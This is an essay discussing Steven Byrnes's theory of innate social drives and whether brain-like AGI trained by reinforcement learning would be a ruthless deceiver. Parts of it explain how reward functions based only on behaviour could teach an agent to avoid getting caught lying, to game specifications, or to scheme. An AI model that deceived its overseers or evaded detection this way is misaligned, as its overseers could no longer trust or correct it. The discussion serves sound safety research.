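# Why most people are not ruthless, and whether a brain-like AI would be

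## The puzzle and five possible answers

A ruthless consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions only by how well it expects them to serve its own goals, so it lies, cheats or harms others whenever that helps. Few people seem to fit this description. Ordinary commerce would hardly work if most people did, since a shop that had to treat every customer and cashier as a potential thief would spend more on guards than it took in. Why people hold back is an old question in moral philosophy and economics. Researchers in AI safety, who work to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, have recently approached it in a different way.

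Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks that the human brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, a method that in machines tends to produce agents that pursue their goals by any means available. If so, something must keep most people from being ruthless. The cause matters because somebody may one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do the whole range of things people can do) on the same principles. Byrnes calls this "brain-like AGI". He distinguishes it from the large language models behind today's chatbots, which he thinks get nearly all their abilities from imitating human writing.

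### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many trials, it learns to favor actions that tend to bring more reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the score. For a chess program, it can be one line of code that gives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Byrnes proposes in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* that a person's reward function consists of innate drives, circuits that, for example, count pain as bad and eating when hungry as good.

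An agent that can only repeat what worked before learns slowly and can't handle a situation it has never met. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a learned model of the world, which the agent uses to predict where an action would probably lead. Byrnes gives an example in the discussion below *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) ("alignment" is the problem of getting an AI to want what its makers intend). Someone enjoys their first visit to a restaurant and goes back a month later. It is a holiday, so the buses run on the weekend schedule, and construction blocks the usual walk to the stop. The person has never made this exact trip but will almost certainly manage it on the first try, because they can plan it using a model of buses, streets and calendars.

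Many systems of this kind use an "actor-critic" arrangement, in which an actor proposes what to do and a critic estimates how much reward will follow, now and later. Suppose the critic values the present situation at 8. The actor's next step brings an immediate reward of 2 and leads to a situation that the critic values at 10. If the agent weights the future at 0.9, the step was worth 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is 3 more than the critic's estimate. The critic then raises its estimate for the first situation, and the actor becomes more inclined to take that step again. In Byrnes's version of the brain, the actor proposes thoughts as well as movements. A mathematician who tries a line of proof and gets nowhere is less likely to try it next time, and Byrnes counts that as reinforcement learning too.

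All of this is a hypothesis when applied to the brain. Byrnes calls it his "hypothesized big picture" in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series halfway point*, where he describes the brain as a weird variant of the actor-critic scheme. He warns in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6: Big picture of motivation* that neuroscience never has a consensus. A sympathetic article in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far from validated in its details". The article explains that Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, builds the world model, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, changes little over a lifetime and supplies the reward signals.

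Some evidence fits the theory. The responses of certain dopamine neurons closely resemble the "3 better than expected" in the calculation above. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where, according to the theory, a long list of inborn rules would be located. But neither finding shows that human deliberation is a search for reward, a claim the argument about ruthlessness depends on.

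### From "bad to lie" to "bad to get caught lying"

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), asks how an AI that founded companies and ran them for years would find actions that work, since it could not be choosing them at random. He sees only two explanations. The AI may imitate skilled humans, and so pick up their scruples along with their skills, but he doubts that imitation can take it far beyond what humans already know. Or it may have desires about the future and search for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and model-based planning both search this way, and nothing in the search itself rules out a deceitful action that scores well.

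The search's goal depends on what the reward function can detect. Suppose a programmer wants an honest machine and punishes it for lying. The programmer can punish only the lies that are discovered, so an agent that learns from those scores and can plan ahead will learn that "it is bad to get caught lying" instead of "it is bad to lie", and will try to avoid detection. Byrnes makes the same prediction about praise: if someone secretly presses a reward button on noticing that a robot is following the rules, the robot will end up wanting people to notice it following the rules. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" when it depends only on outward behavior and outcomes, not on the agent's thoughts. Kind aims are distorted too. "It is good if the human is happy" turns into making the human's happiness as probable as possible, which the agent could do by drugging the human by force.

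Byrnes also appeals to experience with trained systems, such as the cases of "specification gaming" that the AI company DeepMind described in 2020.

A commenter on the post found a gap in the argument. A planner of this type maximizes its own critic's estimate rather than anything in the world directly, and the critic uses concepts that the agent has learned. One of those concepts could in principle be promise-keeping itself, rather than the appearance of it. But the same commenter noted that a long search tends to turn up plans that the critic rates as promise-keeping but that don't keep promises. So the argument seems to establish a tendency, whose strength depends on what the critic has learned to detect.

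If the brain learns this way, the reasoning above implies that adults would tell the truth only while somebody is checking. Byrnes thinks this is false of nearly everyone, and he credits evolution, which he says went "out of its way" to make humans non-ruthless by giving them social instincts. Others, including several commenters on his posts, explain the difference in other ways.

### One sum

The rival explanations are easier to compare if each has a place in the same sum. A wrongful act pays when

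**G − qS − δL − m > 0**

Here G is the gain from the act, q is the chance of detection (between 0 and 1), and S is the punishment if the act is detected, so qS is the expected punishment. L is the later loss of other people's cooperation, such as customers who stay away or friends who stop helping, and δ (delta), also between 0 and 1, is the weight the person gives to the future. m is how bad the act feels to the person doing it, apart from any outside consequence. Even when the sum is positive, the act happens only if it is available and occurs to the person.

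Suppose a clerk could steal 100 from an employer. The chance of detection is 0.1, the punishment is 500, the later loss of cooperation is 200, and the clerk gives the future half weight. The clerk has no conscience, so m is 0.

100 − (0.1 × 500) − (0.5 × 200) − 0 = 100 − 50 − 100 = −50

The clerk leaves the money alone, and colleagues wrongly attribute this to honesty. If the clerk moves to the night shift of a large, anonymous firm, where the chance of detection is 0.01 and the loss of cooperation is only 20, the sum becomes 100 − 5 − 10 = +85. Only an internal penalty above 85 will then stop the clerk from stealing.

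Good conduct is therefore very weak evidence of conscience when other people are watching closely and will remember. We can learn about m only from situations in which the outside restraints (detection, punishment, lost cooperation) are weak or missing.

The sum is crude, but this matters little for sorting explanations. It puts money, prison and guilt on one scale. L is an average that already allows for the chance that nobody finds out. The sum also discounts lost cooperation for delay but not punishment, although courts are slow too.

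### Where the five explanations enter

**Innate social drives** act through m. Byrnes proposes inborn circuits that make people feel good when someone they care about feels good, and when someone they admire would think well of them. To show that such concern exists without incentives, he describes Alice, a retired hospice nurse, alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. There is no phone or camera, and nobody will ever know what she does. She can comfort her daughter, wash the dishes, or torture her daughter out of curiosity. Every outside term in the sum is zero, and Byrnes predicts that more than 90% of Alices would give comfort. The commenter he was answering accepted this for parents, but added that plenty of people decide not to look after their own dying parents. As a thought experiment, the story relies on what readers already believe. It is hard to reconcile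 with the claim that m is always zero, but it gives little evidence of how large m is when the other person is a stranger.

**Internalized norms** also act through m. A person who has internalized a social rule follows it for its own sake, even when breaking it would go unpunished. Byrnes's 2025 post contrasts people who take pride in keeping a norm with people who keep it "transactionally", for as long as the selfish benefit outweighs the selfish cost. Transactional people have an m of zero, weigh the benefit against the cost each time, and keep looking for a way around the norm.

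Drives and norms share a term, so we cannot tell from a single honest act whether a drive or a norm led to it, but we can tell by comparing societies and individuals. An inborn drive should appear in every society and be weak in particular individuals with unusual brains. A learned norm should vary between societies whose members have much the same biology, and it can apply to acts with no visible victim, such as dodging a fare. Byrnes would not expect a clean split, since he holds that people adopt norms because of the drive for approval, and so take up more or less any norm that the people around them admire. On his view, a person without that drive would have few norms.

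**Dependence on other people** concerns L. One commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that humans have an exceptionally long and vulnerable childhood and are bad at surviving alone even as adults, so losing the group's goodwill could be fatal. A commenter on the 2026 post applied the point to private life. Pretending to care about friends and a partner while exploiting them whenever it was safe would fail badly in the long run, because people are good at reading each other and keeping two stories going takes effort. Byrnes disagrees about the effort, since anyone can switch between talking about a television series' plot and talking about its actors and script. He thinks lying drains most people because, not being sociopaths, they find it emotionally unpleasant, which places the difficulty of deceit in m rather than L.

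His more general reply is that a clever selfish agent would treat cooperation as a rule of thumb, cooperating by default but stopping wherever cooperation no longer served it. Wearing boots in the snow is a similar rule. Someone who understands why it is wise will sometimes leave the boots at home, and will do better than a person who wears them every time. This seems right as an objection to L as the full explanation, since L restrains only where L is large. It describes people less well, because they are often not clever enough to spot the exceptions.

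**Short planning horizons** mean a low δ, which can make wrongdoing more or less attractive. Lowering the first clerk's δ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the sum from −50 to 100 − 50 − 20 = +30, so an impatient clerk steals where a patient one would not. But if the gain itself is years away, as in a long fraud or a plot to seize power, a low δ shrinks G too. Short-sightedness should therefore make petty wrongs more common and grand ones rarer. Byrnes partly accepts this explanation, saying that people are not smart and strategic enough about the long term to be very effective as ruthless consequentialists.

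Byrnes also doubts that people reach distant goals by weighing distant rewards. An 18-year-old who wants to become a doctor has never been one, so she can't be going to chemistry class because practicing medicine was rewarding in the past. He thinks that what makes the class attractive to her now is usually pride in a plan that others admire. If he is right, people don't get this daily encouragement for long-term plans they would be ashamed of, and part of what looks like short-term thinking comes from a lack of approval.

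**Lack of opportunity** covers q, S and the condition that the act be available. Most people never have sole charge of a treasury or an army. A commenter on the 2026 post added that even the habit of looking for chances to break the rules may do a person more harm than good, if safe chances are rare and the punishment is heavy. For example, suppose that one in twenty of the clerk's temptations is worth +85, like the night shift, the rest are worth −50, and the clerk cannot tell which is which. Giving in every time then yields 0.05 × 85 − 0.95 × 50, or about −43 on average. The average is positive only if more than 37% of temptations are safe. This result depends on the clerk's poor judgment, though. A clerk who could pick out the safe ones would gain 85 each time and never take the loss, which is Byrnes's point about the boots.

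The cases in the coming sections each shift some terms of the sum while others stay roughly where they were.

| Case | What changes in the sum |
|---|---|
| People who lack the usual social feelings | The part of m that comes from innate drives is low |
| Lost wallets, private dice rolls and anonymous gifts | q and L fall to almost nothing |
| Diplomats who could not be fined | S falls to almost nothing, while m may differ with the norms of the home country |
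| Patient and impatient teenagers | δ differs from person to person |
| Cities without police | q and S fall for everyone at once |
| Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo | q, S and L differ between the two countries, and so do the acts available to the same man |
| Artificial agents trained on reward | m is zero unless the designers build it in |

### Doubts about the premise

Some readers reject the puzzle itself. A commenter on the 2025 post objected that asking what stops people from being ruthless assumes that minds are ruthless underneath and that everything else is a restraint added later. People experience curiosity for its own sake, playfulness and attachment to particular places. The only general intelligence anyone has observed is human and deeply social, yet Byrnes's side treats that observation as the anomaly. The commenter also doubted that understanding people can be separated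 from caring about them. A machine able to manipulate whole societies would need the same social insight that, in humans, is tied to empathy.

Byrnes answered that people often understand others without sympathizing with them. He estimates that roughly 1% of people are fairly sociopathic, and the rest can still read an enemy's mind without sympathy. People lock prison doors because they understand that the prisoners want to leave, and torturers rely on knowing that their victims have feelings. He claims that ruthlessness is the default for one class of algorithm, not for minds in general.

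This deals fairly well with understanding and caring. It is less satisfying on the default, because it is still a hypothesis that the human brain belongs to that class of algorithm. The inquiry can continue without settling this. Someone who thinks that minds are sociable by nature can still ask how much of people's good conduct would remain if nobody were watching, and the answer does not depend on which state one calls natural.

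Other commenters made the opposite complaint, that people are ruthless and Byrnes has not noticed. One listed Caesar in Gaul, the Belgian Congo, the First World War, the Soviet Union and factory farming, and guessed that between 10% and 90% of people in history had routinely taken part in practices that show a callous disregard for the lives of others. That range is so wide that it is barely an estimate, but the idea behind it is more useful. The commenter accepted that people have some intrinsic concern for each other, but thought it was weak and that a very specific arrangement of incentives confines human cruelty mostly to enemies and people out of sight. On this view, m is small, and qS and δL make up most of the sum.

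A commenter on the 2025 post went further, saying that people do act as ruthless power-seekers and only look otherwise because open brutality is a bad strategy, as the Nazis' defeat showed. Byrnes replied that ruthless power-seekers would not watch television, and that some people give their lives for others or drift along with no long-term aim. The commenter answered that watching fiction is probably useful. The claim then risks becoming empty, because if any conduct can count as clever power-seeking, no observation could count against it. The milder view, that m exists and is small, does predict that people should behave much worse wherever they face little risk of being caught or losing others' cooperation.

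Byrnes responds to the list of atrocities by saying that a person who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies is not what anyone normally means by a ruthless sociopath. He readily agrees that such a person, or an AI of the same type, could still be callous and cruel, so "not ruthless" is a much weaker description than "good". The internal cost, m, depends on the act and the victim. It may be enormous for robbing a sister and close to nothing for giving an order that ruins strangers overseas. It can even be negative toward an enemy, because people often want their enemies to suffer, and a community that honors cruelty lowers it further. If m is −100, an attack that gains nothing and carries an expected punishment of 50 still has a net value of +50 for the attacker, who may feel proud of it afterwards.

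## Sympathy and approval as built-in rewards

Byrnes attributes both kindness to friends and cruelty to enemies to the same inborn circuit, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit" in *Social drives 1* (2025). He sorts its rewards by whether someone's brain treats another person as a friend or an enemy, and by whether that other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about me |
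|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: I want them happy, not suffering | Approval Reward: I want them to like and admire me |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them suffering, not happy | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight with them |

A reward here is a signal inside the brain. Eating cheese sets off several rewards in a hungry mouse, but the cheese itself isn't one. The signal can also be negative, so Sympathy Reward includes the displeasure of seeing a friend in pain. The four names describe different groups of situations in which the same circuit fires. Byrnes thinks love, lust, play, loneliness and the wish to be feared come from other circuits.

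### How a brain could detect another person's feelings

An inborn circuit can't contain the idea "my friend Zoe is upset", because people learn everything they know about Zoe after birth, and the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will represent her. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which first proposed the circuit, Byrnes suggests how the brain might solve this problem.

The brainstem has crude inborn detectors for human faces, voices and touch. When one fires, it switches on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A system mostly in and around the amygdala learns which thoughts tend to occur when the flag is on. Later it can switch on the flag without the detectors, so thinking about an absent friend has some of the effect of seeing her.

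The brain is also constantly learning how the idea of a feeling, such as stress, goes with the body's actual state. Normally that idea follows signals from the person's own body. Byrnes proposes that the flag interrupts this connection for a fraction of a second. During that time, any idea of a feeling in the cortex has to come from what the person is thinking about, which is Zoe. If Zoe seems stressed, the idea of stress becomes active, and the hypothalamus and brainstem treat it as information about her. Byrnes calls this a "transient empathetic simulation", but adds that even this term may be an overstatement, because the brain may only have learned to associate Zoe with stress, without taking her point of view.

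Two more quantities determine what the signal does. The friend-or-enemy setting decides whether Zoe's stress feels bad or good. Physiological arousal, the jump in alertness on noticing someone, tracks how much is at stake and makes the reaction stronger or weaker. Byrnes draws this as a circuit diagram, but a product captures most of it:

**social reward = F × A × P**

F runs from −1 for a bitter enemy to +1 for a close friend, A is arousal, and P is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. Suppose a neighbor is miserable (F = 0.5, A = 1, P = −4). The reward is −2. If the miserable person is instead the boss, who is equally friendly but matters more (A = 3), the reward is −6. For an equally miserable hated rival who matters as much as the boss (F = −0.5, A = 3), it is +6. These invented numbers illustrate how m, the internal penalty for hurting someone, can be large for one victim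 and negative for another with the same circuit.

Byrnes thinks the friend-or-enemy setting is less smooth than the formula suggests. He expects it to involve two groups of cells that suppress each other, like the hypothalamic cells for hunger and fullness, so that crossing zero changes the kind of behavior as well as its strength.

A commenter on *Social drives 1* described a case that fits the table badly. A friend wins an award, and you feel envious and half wish they had failed, even though you still regard them as a friend and they aren't thinking about you. The commenter cited 1988 work by Tesser and colleagues, which found that being outperformed on something that matters to you is more threatening when the other person is close to you. When another reader raised the similar case of "frenemies", Byrnes answered that we can switch quickly between seeing someone as a friend and as an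 enemy, depending on what we notice about them. That could explain envy too, but only if some further process makes us see a friend as an enemy when they do well, and Byrnes has not worked out how the switch happens.

### Looking away

Sympathy Reward can restrain people only when the circuit fires, and Byrnes lists five ways it may not. A person may not think about the victim at all. They may think about the victim without really seeing a person, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of a face. They may regard the victim as an enemy or as unimportant, or believe the victim is doing fine.

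These lapses can also bring relief. A suffering friend is unpleasant to think about, and helping is only one way to end that feeling. It is usually easier to look away, or to decide that the friend deserved it or isn't really in pain. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why people don't always do this. He suggests that they like to imagine being seen as compassionate, that anxiety pulls their attention back to the friend, and that love and a general interest in other people also play a part.

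Sympathy can also motivate acts that most people consider wrong. On its own, it would lead people to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink against their wishes, or to make someone feel better now even if it left them worse off later. Byrnes thinks approval usually outweighs sympathy in the case of the drink, because people don't want to be someone who does that.

This makes m less dependable than the story of Alice and her dying daughter suggested. Alice can't avoid seeing her daughter, but an official who signs an order affecting strangers can easily avoid picturing them, and so may never feel sympathy for them. This fits the commenter's view that human cruelty falls mostly on enemies and people out of sight.

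### From a conversation to an imagined audience

The circuit fires especially strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face you or says "hey". The other person is nearly always thinking about you then. If your brain mostly registers Zoe's pleasure while she is looking at you, you will learn to want her to be pleased with you in particular. Byrnes therefore attributes both compassion and the wish to be liked to this circuit.

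Byrnes attributes compassion and the wish for approval to the same circuit, but his impression is that they vary fairly independently. He explains this by differences in what triggers the circuit. He imagines a person, Phoebe, who barely reacts to someone in the corner of her eye or a voice across the room, but reacts reliably to eye contact. She ends up with a strong wish for approval and rather little compassion. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern, because they notice distant people readily but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a single circuit could account for either a close or a loose link between the two traits.

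Approval Reward starts with other people's reactions. If you bring Zoe good news and she beams at you, that feels good. But the reward can also come from thought alone. For example, someone important might say something confusing, and an hour later, when you're alone, you realize it was a compliment and feel good.

If a thought is enough to trigger the reward, people can also supply the thought themselves. Imagining that a friend is impressed is much less rewarding than the real thing, but it is immediate and takes no effort. Byrnes guesses that a typical person does this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. He noticed himself doing it when he asked why a compliment from someone he admired made him want to reread his own blog post. He concluded that he was imagining the other person enjoying each paragraph as he read it.

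Byrnes thinks this is often what we call pride. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little of it when putting on a pair, and a little more when mocking a stranger's skinny ones. Over time it affects what people regard as their real selves. Suppose someone likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If their friends admire the outdoors, they will probably see walking as what they truly want and reading as an addiction that kept them from it. Among bookish friends, they will call the walk restlessness. They use willpower to act on whichever desire their friends admire, and would strengthen that desire in themselves if they could.

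This is how a social rule could become an internalized norm, which the person experiences as their own wish.

The approval of some people matters much more than that of others. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds but ignore forty-year-olds or deliberately break their rules. Byrnes lists both honesty and ruthlessness among the norms that Approval Reward can support. It can also tempt people to break norms, since taking undeserved credit, flattering the boss and hiding bad news all win approval. Approval Reward therefore restrains people only as much as the people they admire would want.

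Suppose a woman could do something that her friend would hate, and she is sure that he will never find out. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward clearly discourages her "at least in the short term", but perhaps only slightly. The act feels bad because it resembles earlier ones that ended in her being caught. Knowing that she is safe doesn't remove the feeling at once, just as someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider in it stays nervous. Byrnes also expects people to break norms sometimes because they are confident of getting away with it.

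### Why the penalty does not wear off

Byrnes uses another spider example to explain why a feeling that rests on resemblance might not fade. We would expect it to fade because each time Alice does something wrong unobserved and faces no consequences, her brain has a chance to learn that unobserved wrongs are different from observed ones.

The genome can build a detector for roughly the shape and movement of a large spider, and connect it to punishment. A nearby spider that is out of sight is dangerous too, but no inborn detector can pick it up if you know about it only because someone told you. Your learned values may carry over from the visible spider to the hidden one for a while, because the two ideas have much in common. But if the reward system produces no punishment whenever the spider is hidden, you will learn that hidden spiders are fine and that you can deal with a visible one by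 closing your eyes.

If the reward system itself reacts to the thought, however, thinking about the hidden spider brings real punishment every time, so there is nothing to unlearn. Byrnes calls this generalization "upstream" of the reward signal, and he calls generalization in the learned values "downstream".

A standard learning rule shows how much this matters. Let V be how bad unobserved cheating seems, leaving aside whatever the cheat gains. After each occasion, the brain moves V a tenth of the way toward the reward r that actually arrived:

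**V ← V + 0.1(r − V)**

Suppose that unobserved cheating starts at −10 because it resembles cheating that people saw and punished. If nothing bad happens the first time, r is 0, and V becomes −10 + 0.1 × 10 = −9. If the reward system reacts to the thought with −8, V becomes −10 + 0.1 × 2 = −9.8. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Occasions | V if r = 0 | V if r = −8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10 |
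| 5 | −5.9 | −9.2 |
| 10 | −3.5 | −8.7 |
| 20 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 50 | −0.1 | −8.0 |

With no reaction to the thought, a gain worth 5 outweighs the penalty after seven occasions. With a reaction of −8, it never does.

In the long run, V settles at r, wherever it started. A strict upbringing can set the starting point, but the lasting penalty depends on how strongly the reward system reacts to the thought alone. This is a problem for Approval Reward, because Byrnes describes imagined approval as much weaker than real approval. If imagined disapproval is worth −1 instead of −8, a gain of 5 outweighs the penalty after eight occasions, only one later than with no reaction at all. Sympathy might leave a larger lasting penalty, since Byrnes says that the thought of distant suffering can hurt as much as stubbing a toe.

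The reaction of −8 must not wear off either. It comes from a learned predictor, which could also learn that nothing happens when nobody is there. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes proposes that the predictor learns only while the senses are detecting an actual person. The rest of the time it still produces reactions but doesn't learn, so time alone doesn't erase the compassion people acquire in company.

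This gate would have to stay nearly shut. If it leaked enough to move the predictor 1% of the way toward zero on each solitary occasion, the reaction of −8 would shrink to about −6.5 after 20 occasions and to about −1.1 after 200, unless meetings with real people built it up again. In an exchange that Byrnes copied into the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, someone also objected that the gate isn't selective. If a spider appears in a dark corner, why don't you also become afraid of the corner, the person beside you and the fabric of your shirt? Byrnes replied that attention moves about ten times a second and that the spider seizes it, so few other things are in mind when the learning happens.

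Phobias suggest that some reactions resist unlearning in roughly this way. A person can meet thousands of harmless garden spiders and remain terrified, because the idea of a spider triggers fear by itself and nothing in the brain marks that fear as mistaken. Recovery may take carefully planned exposure. But most people don't have phobias, and the comparison doesn't show whether ordinary guilt is as hard to unlearn.

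Byrnes tests the idea with a story in which an all-powerful being offers him a button. Pressing it puts an annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien too far away ever to affect him, and prevents 100,000 people from catching HIV. Nobody will ever know, and he presses it. The offers get worse every day, and by the tenth the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, and expects that anyone would. A machine with a behaviorist reward function would gradually learn to accept, because breaking rules undetected would have been rewarded each time, as Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (RL is reinforcement learning). His own reward function is non-behaviorist, meaning that it also depends on what he is thinking, and he finds the thought of the dead aliens painful.

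A reward function can depend on an agent's thoughts without making the agent kind. Curiosity also rewards people for their thoughts, and Byrnes thinks a curiosity reward would make a machine more dangerous.

The alien story is weaker as evidence about people. A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* replied that we don't need to imagine distant aliens, because for most of history people lived alongside slaves and saw their suffering daily without objecting. The commenter concluded that much of morality is learned from culture, and cited utilitarianism, the view that everyone's happiness counts equally, which hardly anyone held before the 18th century but some people now feel viscerally. Byrnes's theory can accommodate slavery, because a slave owner may see slaves as unimportant or not quite as people, but this implies that culture does much to determine whom the circuit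 protects.

### What the evidence supports

Nobody has observed the compassion / spite circuit. Byrnes inferred it from everyday experience, evolutionary reasoning and findings about other parts of the brain. He doesn't know where the "thinking of a conspecific" flag is, though he guesses it is in the medial preoptic area of the hypothalamus. He suspects that the friend and enemy cells are among hundreds of small hypothalamic cell groups that nobody has studied. He is very sure of the inborn detectors and the learning system that extends them, fairly comfortable with the transient simulations, and describes the circuit itself as speculative and "oversimplified at best". The May 2026 preprint version, also titled *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the proposal as a sketch.

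He suggests that researchers look for it by finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where they send their signals, and studying each destination in turn. If none of the destinations behaved like a flag that also comes on at the thought of an absent companion, the theory would be in doubt.

Some animal experiments fit the friendly half of the table. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* cites Márquez and colleagues (2015), who found that rats choose the arm of a T-shaped maze that helps another rat, and Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free a trapped companion only if they feel friendly toward it. The second result is stronger evidence, since a drive to help any rat in distress wouldn't distinguish friends from others. But Byrnes accepts that neither result requires his circuit, because happy rats might make a certain squeak that other rats simply find rewarding.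 He found no evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they hate, as opposed to attacking on the spot, so the unfriendly half of the table has less support.

The hypothalamus seems to be involved in social motivation. In *Are we wired for kindness*, a short film script for the Society for Neuroscience's public website, Radtke (2025) describes how one part of it, the paraventricular nucleus, releases oxytocin when people decide to give to charity, which produces a feeling of connection. Byrnes also cites 2025 work on loneliness by Liu and colleagues, but he assigns loneliness to a separate circuit. Wanting company is different from wanting one's companions to be happy, and a ruthless person may get lonely too. These findings make it more likely that evolution built social rewards into the hypothalamus, but they don't show that any of those rewards makes the thought of betraying a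 friend unpleasant.

### Learning to care without a special circuit

Other writers think people could acquire much of this through ordinary learning. Shard theory, a school of thought in AI safety, holds that human values form mostly as the brain learns from simple rewards. On this view, a child whose honesty keeps leading to comfort and play might come to value honesty itself, without an inborn circuit that rewards approval.

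Byrnes objects that a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. If people value honesty because it leads to comfort, then the brain should eventually learn when lying leads to more comfort, and the desire to be honest should fade as V does when r is 0.

However, his own work contains a possible answer. He has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". An agent that understands how its desires change can avoid experiences that would change them. Someone who already values honesty could avoid lying for the same reason. In the calculation above, V changes only when the person cheats and learns from it, so someone who never cheats stays at −10 even without any reaction from the reward system. This probably works better for murder than for small lies, because most people tell small lies sometimes, and an early exception makes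 the next one easier.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in an exchange with Byrnes that people have fewer inborn drives than Byrnes proposes. He thinks human learning depends mainly on curiosity and "empowerment", a drive to have more influence over what happens next. On his account, status-seeking follows from empowerment once other people are around. He explains guilt as regret combined with empathy, and revenge as something people plan when they are angry.

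Byrnes replied that people usually crave revenge for its own sake, sometimes sacrificing everything else they want, rather than pursuing it because they have worked out that it would be useful. He also argued that people seek status in every culture, but that how strongly they seek it varies among people who grew up in the same one. He would expect less variation if status-seeking were just a good strategy that everyone learns. This is reasonable evidence for an inborn contribution, although people who grow up in the same culture also differ in their experiences and their talent for gaining status.

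The disagreement was narrower than it looked. Cannell accepted that anger and empathy have some inborn circuitry, and that a learner could be competent without empathy. He doubted only that the list of inborn circuits needs to be as long as Byrnes thinks. Both men believe that m in the sum comes at least partly from something evolution added, which general intelligence doesn't supply. They dispute how much of the rest, including the wish for approval, people learn.

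A commenter on *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 13* suggested that even a simpler reaction, fear of strangers, may not need its own circuit. Infants soon learn that some things move by themselves and don't follow the simple rules that predict how objects fall. This unpredictability might be enough to frighten them.

Kaj Sotala's *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a different explanation. He observes that nearly all social life requires people to predict what others want. Two people carrying a table can usually tell without speaking who should take which end, and a shopper knows how the cashier expects a customer to act. Sotala proposes that love and kindness add one small component to this ability, which makes it pleasant when the predicted wishes come true. He has no interest in ball-jointed dolls, but he is happy when a friend who collects them gets a new one, because he can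 imagine her delight. He thinks the feeling itself is simple, though evolution may have produced complicated rules for when people have it.

In Sotala's table example, if a despot and a servant are the carriers, the despot takes the nearer end and the servant walks farther. Each has to predict the other accurately, though they may hate each other. Accurate prediction can therefore exist without kindness, which requires the added component. Sotala expects that component to be easy to come by, whereas Byrnes's theory needs inborn detectors, a flag, a friend-or-enemy setting and a gate on learning to do the same job. Sotala concedes that people may find others' pain easy to feel because they model other minds with the same equipment as their own, which would make the component seem simpler to them than it is. A reader of his post sensibly suggested that anyone who thinks caring about others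 is simple should try to write it as code or mathematics.

### How punishment for breaking norms could begin

The desire for approval seems to explain well why people follow norms, since they want admirers to see them doing it. It explains less clearly why they punish others for breaking them. A commenter objected that punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign that you value honesty. Before anyone punished liars, nobody could have learned to see it that way, so nobody would have expected approval for being the first to do it. Sympathy for the victim could explain how people began to punish harmful acts, but not harmless ones such as wearing the wrong clothes.

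Byrnes answered with a two-step account. The first step is an ordinary conflict of interest and doesn't yet involve norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will order only one. Beth makes Alice's evening worse by pushing for sushi, so Alice's brain treats Beth somewhat less as a friend and more as an enemy, and Alice gets angry and wants to hurt her.

Everyone sees many such quarrels and learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike. Carol admires Doris, who likes baggy jeans. If Carol snaps at Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will conclude that Carol favors baggy jeans too. Carol expects this, and the expectation feels good. She may work herself up into real anger or just act angry. Either way, she punishes Ella for something that harmed nobody.

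The commenter found this plausible, as long as Byrnes could explain how the friend-or-enemy setting changes. Byrnes had left that question open, and the envy case depends on it too. The reply still answers the objection as stated, because the anger that starts the pattern comes from wanting different things, and approval is needed only to spread it.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophy paper, argues that approval and disapproval have acted as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that this is how norms began to spread. If so, a disapproving look would be a mild punishment even when nobody planned it as a signal. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a bolder proposal, that people have a psychological system specifically for norms, which leads them to pick up local rules, obey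 them and punish those who don't. This would explain enforcement too, but it would require evolution to have built more than a liking for approval.

Morris and Cushman (2018) place the competing theories of norm compliance within reinforcement learning and ask which variable a norm changes. The same question helps separate the views here. A norm might change what people expect to happen to them, so they would obey only while someone may be watching. It might change the learned value V, and that change would last for a while after the watchers leave. Or it might change what the reward system reacts to, so a person would feel an internal penalty for breaking the norm even when alone, for as long as the reaction lasts.

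## People who lack the usual social feelings

If inborn social rewards keep most people from being ruthless, then people who feel those rewards only weakly should lie, cheat and harm others more than most people do, even when they reason normally and live under the same laws. People with psychopathy provide the nearest thing to a test of this. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked mainly by callousness, shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and antisocial behavior. Byrnes usually says "sociopath", a looser word for much the same kind of person.

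### What the checklist measures

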